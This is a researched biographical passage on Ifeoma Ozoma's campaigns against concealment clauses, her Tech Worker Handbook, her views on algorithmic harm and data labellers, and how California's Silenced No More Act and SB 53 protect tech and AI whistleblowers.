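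Google refused to talk to the coalition. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told shareholders in an April 2022 filing that its agreements "do not prohibit the disclosure of facts underlying claims of harassment or discrimination", as quoted in Open MIC's *Salesforce says NDAs will no longer prevent employees from speaking out*. This sentence describes agreements that already allowed disclosure, although Hinchliffe treats it as a commitment to narrow Google's NDAs. In an earlier settlement with shareholders, Alphabet had also agreed to limit concealment clauses, according to Open MIC's *Apple Shareholders Reject Company Recommendation and Vote for Transparency on Concealment Clauses*. The coalition may have persuaded Google to state its position publicly but not to change any contract.

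A biography published with Ozoma's 2026 interview says the coalition expanded the California protections "globally". Apple's promise not to enforce certain terms applies worldwide, but the Salesforce and Microsoft changes cover only US employees.

The coalition's proposals went to a vote at six companies. They won majorities at Apple, IBM (65 per cent) and Twitter (69 per cent), according to Open MIC's *Pulling back the curtain on concealment clauses*. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, 62 per cent of the votes from independent shareholders supported the proposal, but company insiders held enough voting power to defeat it.

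### The Tech Worker Handbook

Ozoma published the Tech Worker Handbook, a free website, on 6 October 2021, the day before Newsom signed the Act. Since going public about Pinterest, she had received, by her estimate, thousands of messages, many from people asking for advice, and she could not keep answering them one by one. She told Hendrix that the handbook brought together existing information that nobody had gathered in one place.

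The site is for anyone who works for a technology company, including contractors, warehouse staff, cooks and content moderators. Ozoma, in *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*, stresses that it is neither a set of instructions nor a call to blow the whistle. It has four guides, each by a different partner:

- **Legal**, by The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers;
- **Media**, by Lioness, which helps workers tell their stories publicly;
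- **Security**, by Matt Mitchell and colleagues at Elite Strategy Global;
- **Stories**, by the Whistleblowing International Network, which helps technology workers give their own accounts.

Ozoma advises workers to decide, before speaking out, what they want to achieve and whether they can afford to lose their pay and health insurance. She also advises them to find out whether a lawyer would work on contingency, taking a share of any winnings instead of fees. The legal guide covers what to consider before, during and after speaking out, but it does not replace a lawyer's advice on a particular case.

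The media guide explains what it means to be a source and to speak "on background", and how to keep control of a story. Ozoma wanted workers to know that they do not have to answer every question or speak on the record, and that they can publish their own account before going to a reporter. The security guide covers surveillance by employers. It is for workers who have only company devices or whose own phones and laptops carry company-managed software, and for those who may face harassment or private investigators after they become known.

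Ozoma had also hoped to offer direct financial help. Slides from Omidyar Network's February 2021 event *The Tech We Want* included a proposal for grants to whistleblowers who had lost their jobs and needed medical care or therapy. Omidyar Network was still working out the plan then, and the handbook's welcome page did not list the grants among its resources at launch.

MIT Technology Review reported that the handbook received 30,000 hits on its first day, which is the main evidence of its use. Interest was unusually high that week because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal documents, had testified to the US Senate the day before. Ozoma also said that several reporters had been eager to share the handbook with their sources. Neither the hits nor the reporters' interest shows how many workers followed the advice or whether it protected them.

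## What has she done since, and what does she say about AI?

In December 2022, Karimi reported in a CNN profile, *This former tech worker is helping change laws for people who get laid off*, that Ozoma was running her consultancy, Earthseed, and also held a post as director of tech accountability at a new centre in the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), called the Center on Race and Digital Justice. The centre's director is Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about racism in search engines. UCLA's faculty profile, *Safiya U. Noble*, uses the centre's original name, but Noble's own biography now calls it the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. Neither UCLA nor Ozoma appears to have published the dates of her post there.

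She later became Director of Technology Policy at Kapor Center Advocacy, which is linked to the Kapor Center, an organisation in Oakland, California, that works on racial equality in technology. She took the job between Karimi's profile and January 2026, when she and De Angelis published their interview under her new title. According to Kapor Center's staff profile, she "was the Founder of Earthseed" before she joined. The past tense suggests the consultancy no longer takes clients, though she does not seem to have announced its closure.

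Her profile lists no bill or campaign from her time at Kapor. In a March 2023 policy paper, Kapor Center (2023) set out nine areas of technology policy, including harm from AI, and argued that unregulated technology disproportionately harms communities of colour. These are the organisation's priorities, and Ozoma's role in pursuing them is not public.

### Honours and a film

Most of her honours came within about a year of the Silenced No More Act. The Root ranked her 31st on The Root 100, its 2021 list of influential Black Americans. It cited her work against vaccine misinformation, her decision to break her NDA, the Act and the Tech Worker Handbook. The Root also wrote that she resigned over Pinterest's June 2020 statement about Black Lives Matter, but she had left in May.

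In 2022, Time put her on its TIME100 Next list of emerging leaders. Ellen Pao, the technology investor who wrote the tribute, praised her for finding where a small effort would lead to larger changes. The BBC (2022) included her in its 100 Women list for the Act and the handbook, and reported that Pinterest said it supported the legislation.

*My NDA*, a 2026 documentary by Juliane Dressner and Miriam Shor, follows Ozoma and two other people who broke their silence. According to American Cinematheque's *My NDA* (2026), the non-disclosure agreements they had signed forbade them even to acknowledge signing. That March, Ozoma joined a lawyer, a journalist and Shor on a panel at the SXSW festival in Austin. The panel, SXSW's *The Risks of Making a Film About NDAs* (2026), covered the legal danger that such agreements created for the film's participants and the production.

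Karimi reports that Ozoma signed the NDA she broke when she left Pinterest, which conflicts with Michigan Public's account of a standard employee agreement.

### Algorithms people cannot refuse

Ozoma gave her most detailed views on AI in July 2023, in Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI*, a conversation with Noble and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Gebru says Google fired her from its ethical AI team after a dispute over a research paper, while Google says she resigned. The day before Gebru left, she phoned Ozoma, who was already planning the handbook and told her to take notes.

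Ozoma said that she was not a computer scientist but knew policy, and that the three of them were not against technology. She mainly distinguished products that people choose from systems that others use on them. People can decide not to use ChatGPT or Facebook, but they usually cannot refuse an algorithm that a hospital, a lender or a police force has chosen, so she considered such algorithms more dangerous. She blamed the companies, and regulators "who don't understand or just don't care".

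One of her examples was kidney care for Black patients. She did not name an algorithm, but the best-known case is the formula that laboratories use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. A widely used 2009 version raised the result by about 16 per cent for Black patients. This made their kidneys look healthier, which could delay a referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant waiting list. In 2021 a task force from two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race, and the national transplant network has since barred the use of formulas that include race for its waiting list.

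This case supports her point about choice, since patients did not pick the formula and many would not have known about it. But it is weaker evidence about AI. The formula was published and simple enough for a doctor to work out on a calculator, so critics could see the adjustment for race and campaign against it. The same bias would be harder to find in a system that had learned it from millions of medical records.

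Her other example was her own mortgage. When she bought her house in New Mexico, she said, she could have been refused a loan depending on which algorithm the lender used. Her complaint was that applicants have no say in the method, though she did not argue that human lenders were fairer. One could reply that human loan officers discriminate too, and that software is easier to test for bias than a person because testers can run thousands of applications through it. American lenders must also give reasons when they turn someone down, whether or not software made the decision. The applicant can then try another lender, although this helps less if the second one uses similar software.

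She made the same complaint about face recognition. She said that police had arrested people because software wrongly matched their faces to a database, and that nobody can opt out of a database that a company has built by copying photographs from the internet. Such arrests have happened, including Robert Williams's in Detroit in 2020. But she went too far when she said there were "no guardrails anywhere". San Francisco had banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and Illinois lets residents sue companies that collect their face data without consent, though most Americans had neither protection.

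Her work on misinformation gave her a different worry about chatbots. A bad answer is a problem, she said, but presenting it as the only answer and hiding the sources is worse, because readers then cannot look them up and judge for themselves. This is compatible with her work at Pinterest, where she helped cut vaccine results down to four sources, because users could still see which organisation had written each result. Her criticism is now somewhat dated. Many chatbots search the web and link to what they find, though a link helps only if readers open it and the page supports the answer.

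Ozoma thought regulation was the most important remedy because it would reach the most people. She said large shareholders could also step in, since banks and funds that own one to three per cent of a company have real influence over it. She had less faith in appeals to chief executives. She would have nothing to say to them unless their general counsels were in the room, because lawyers assess risk, and harming workers or consumers does not currently cost a company enough to count as a risk. If she ran one of these companies, she would begin by compensating people it had already harmed, including workers it had underpaid and users whose privacy it had violated.

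Her reliance on legislators is in some tension with her description of them as "bought and paid for" by technology companies. She pointed out that Google and others fund both parties. Her own experience is more encouraging, because California passed the Silenced No More Act by large margins despite opposition from the state's Chamber of Commerce. But that bill regulated employment contracts in every industry and did not restrict any technology company's products.

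### The people who label the data

AI companies need people to label data. Some tag text and images for a model to learn from, and others read violent or abusive material so that the company can train a model to avoid it. Ozoma told De Angelis that large language models would be impossible without these workers, and that companies deliberately keep them apart from the engineers. She said a company spreads the work over several outside agencies so that its own staff cannot easily reach the labellers and it can say it never hired them.

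Bloomberg had raised with OpenAI a related accusation that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for making ChatGPT less toxic. OpenAI's chief technology officer answered that the company had chosen the contractor for its "known safety standards" and had since stopped using it. If OpenAI chose the contractor partly for how it treated its staff, it had accepted some responsibility for their conditions. Ozoma's figure of "cents an hour" is lower than the rate reported in that case.

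Indirect employment is common in the industry. In 2019 Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 direct employees, according to New York Times figures in the MacArthur Foundation's *Safeguards for Tech’s Shadow Workforce*. But the 121,000 includes contractors of every kind, and the figure doesn't show why Google used them. Agencies also let a company take on many people for a short project, so companies would have a reason to use them even if they offered no legal protection.

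That protection is incomplete. People of Color in Tech (2022) reports that Daniel Motaung, a content moderator in Kenya, brought a case against both Facebook and its contractor, Sama. In September 2024 a Kenyan appeal court allowed the claim against Facebook's parent company, Meta, to proceed. Ozoma thinks traditional union organising is "next to impossible" for people who do not work for the same company. Motaung lost his job even though he had joined with hundreds of co-workers at the same employer to demand better pay and conditions.

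She therefore puts more hope in journalists, who can tell engineers about workers they will never meet, and in groups such as TechEquity. TechEquity and a large union have published research on contract labour, and TechEquity has also proposed a California bill to expand protections for laid-off workers.

### Speaking out in 2026

Ozoma believes it has become much harder to speak out since she did so in 2020. She told De Angelis that the federal government was retaliating against permanent residents and threatening to take away citizens' passports. The best-known cases, she said, involved people who could get press attention, and she expected that the public would never hear of many others.

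Layoffs were another reason. Ozoma said she had "no doubt" that managers at technology companies had put many workers who had complained on their layoff lists. She offered no figures, and the claim would be hard to check because companies rarely explain why they chose one person over another. Her broader point does not depend on it, since people may well keep quiet during layoffs whether or not their employer is punishing anyone. Gebru had told Bloomberg in 2023 that the layoffs had frightened many technology workers.

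The risk is greater in the United States because many people get their health insurance through their jobs. Ozoma told Bloomberg that separating insurance from employment would let more employees talk about harm they saw in the technology they were building. She said she would never have hired a lawyer while at Pinterest if her family had relied on her insurance.

Federal law lets most workers at larger companies who lose their jobs stay on the employer's health plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the full premium, including the share the employer used to cover, just when their salary stops. Ozoma's reform would remove that cost, but it would not replace the salary or repair the person's reputation with other employers. Ozoma, who said "I don't believe in martyrdom," accepts that housing and food matter too.

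She also argued that federal agencies had become less useful to workers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles discrimination complaints, had lost many of its lawyers, she said, and was now as likely to rule for the employer. After President Trump removed two of its members, the commission did have too few to make some major decisions for much of 2025. But it does not issue binding rulings against private employers. A worker whose complaint it rejects can still go to court, though doing so is expensive without the agency's help. State agencies such as California's also still take complaints.

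State laws also leave gaps. Ozoma described a team whose manager is protected in California while the people being harmed work in Texas, Louisiana or New York. New York was a poor example because it had restricted NDAs in discrimination settlements since 2019, but the gap exists elsewhere. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 covers only sexual harassment and assault, and only agreements signed before the dispute began. Ozoma wants Congress to go as far as California did.

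De Angelis asked Ozoma about technology companies' work for armed forces in Gaza and elsewhere. Her shareholder campaigns had worked by showing investors that discrimination could cost them money. She did not expect that method to succeed where the government supports the arms sales, as she said it does in the United States, Britain and Germany. She suggested that activists in Ireland, where many of the companies have their international headquarters, could pressure a more sympathetic government.

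### Warnings about AI safety

Ozoma does not appear to have taken a public position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The Bloomberg conversation covered the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models. Gebru called the letter "completely unhinged" because it treated AI as magical, while ordinary algorithms were already keeping people from getting mortgages and medical care. Noble thought its signatories wanted time to catch up with their competitors. No remark about the letter in the transcript is clearly Ozoma's.

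Her legislation gives such warnings only limited protection. The Silenced No More Act protects workers who talk about conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful, but a company can release a dangerous AI model without breaking any law. Suppose an engineer finds that a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and her employer releases it anyway. Her NDA may cover the test results, and the Act would not help her unless she had reason to believe the release was illegal.

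California addressed part of this problem with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to implement their June 2025 recommendations, according to a California Legislature analysis. The bill's sponsors were Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, not Earthseed or Kapor Center Advocacy.

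| | Silenced No More Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What workers may disclose | Conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful, including discrimination | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| Whom it protects | Workers in any industry | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
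| Whom they may tell | Anyone, including the press | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |

Frontier developers are the companies that train the models requiring the most computing power. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The engineer in the example could therefore report the weapons risk to the Attorney General if safety was part of her job, even if the release was legal, but she could not rely on SB 53 if she went to a newspaper. The largest developers must also give employees like her an anonymous way to report internally. The early version of the bill analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee already included this idea.

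SB 53 and the Silenced No More Act may overlap in one respect. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so some broken safety promises are now unlawful. An employee who saw such a breach might be able to discuss it publicly under the Silenced No More Act. Her employer could answer that the Act concerns unlawful acts "in the workplace" and was never meant to cover broken safety promises.

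SB 53's whistleblower rules do not cover the everyday harms that Ozoma talks about most, such as an unfair mortgage decision or a mistaken arrest, because these fall far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The rules also do not cover data labellers who work for outside agencies. In July 2025 the bill still protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but the final law left contractors out.
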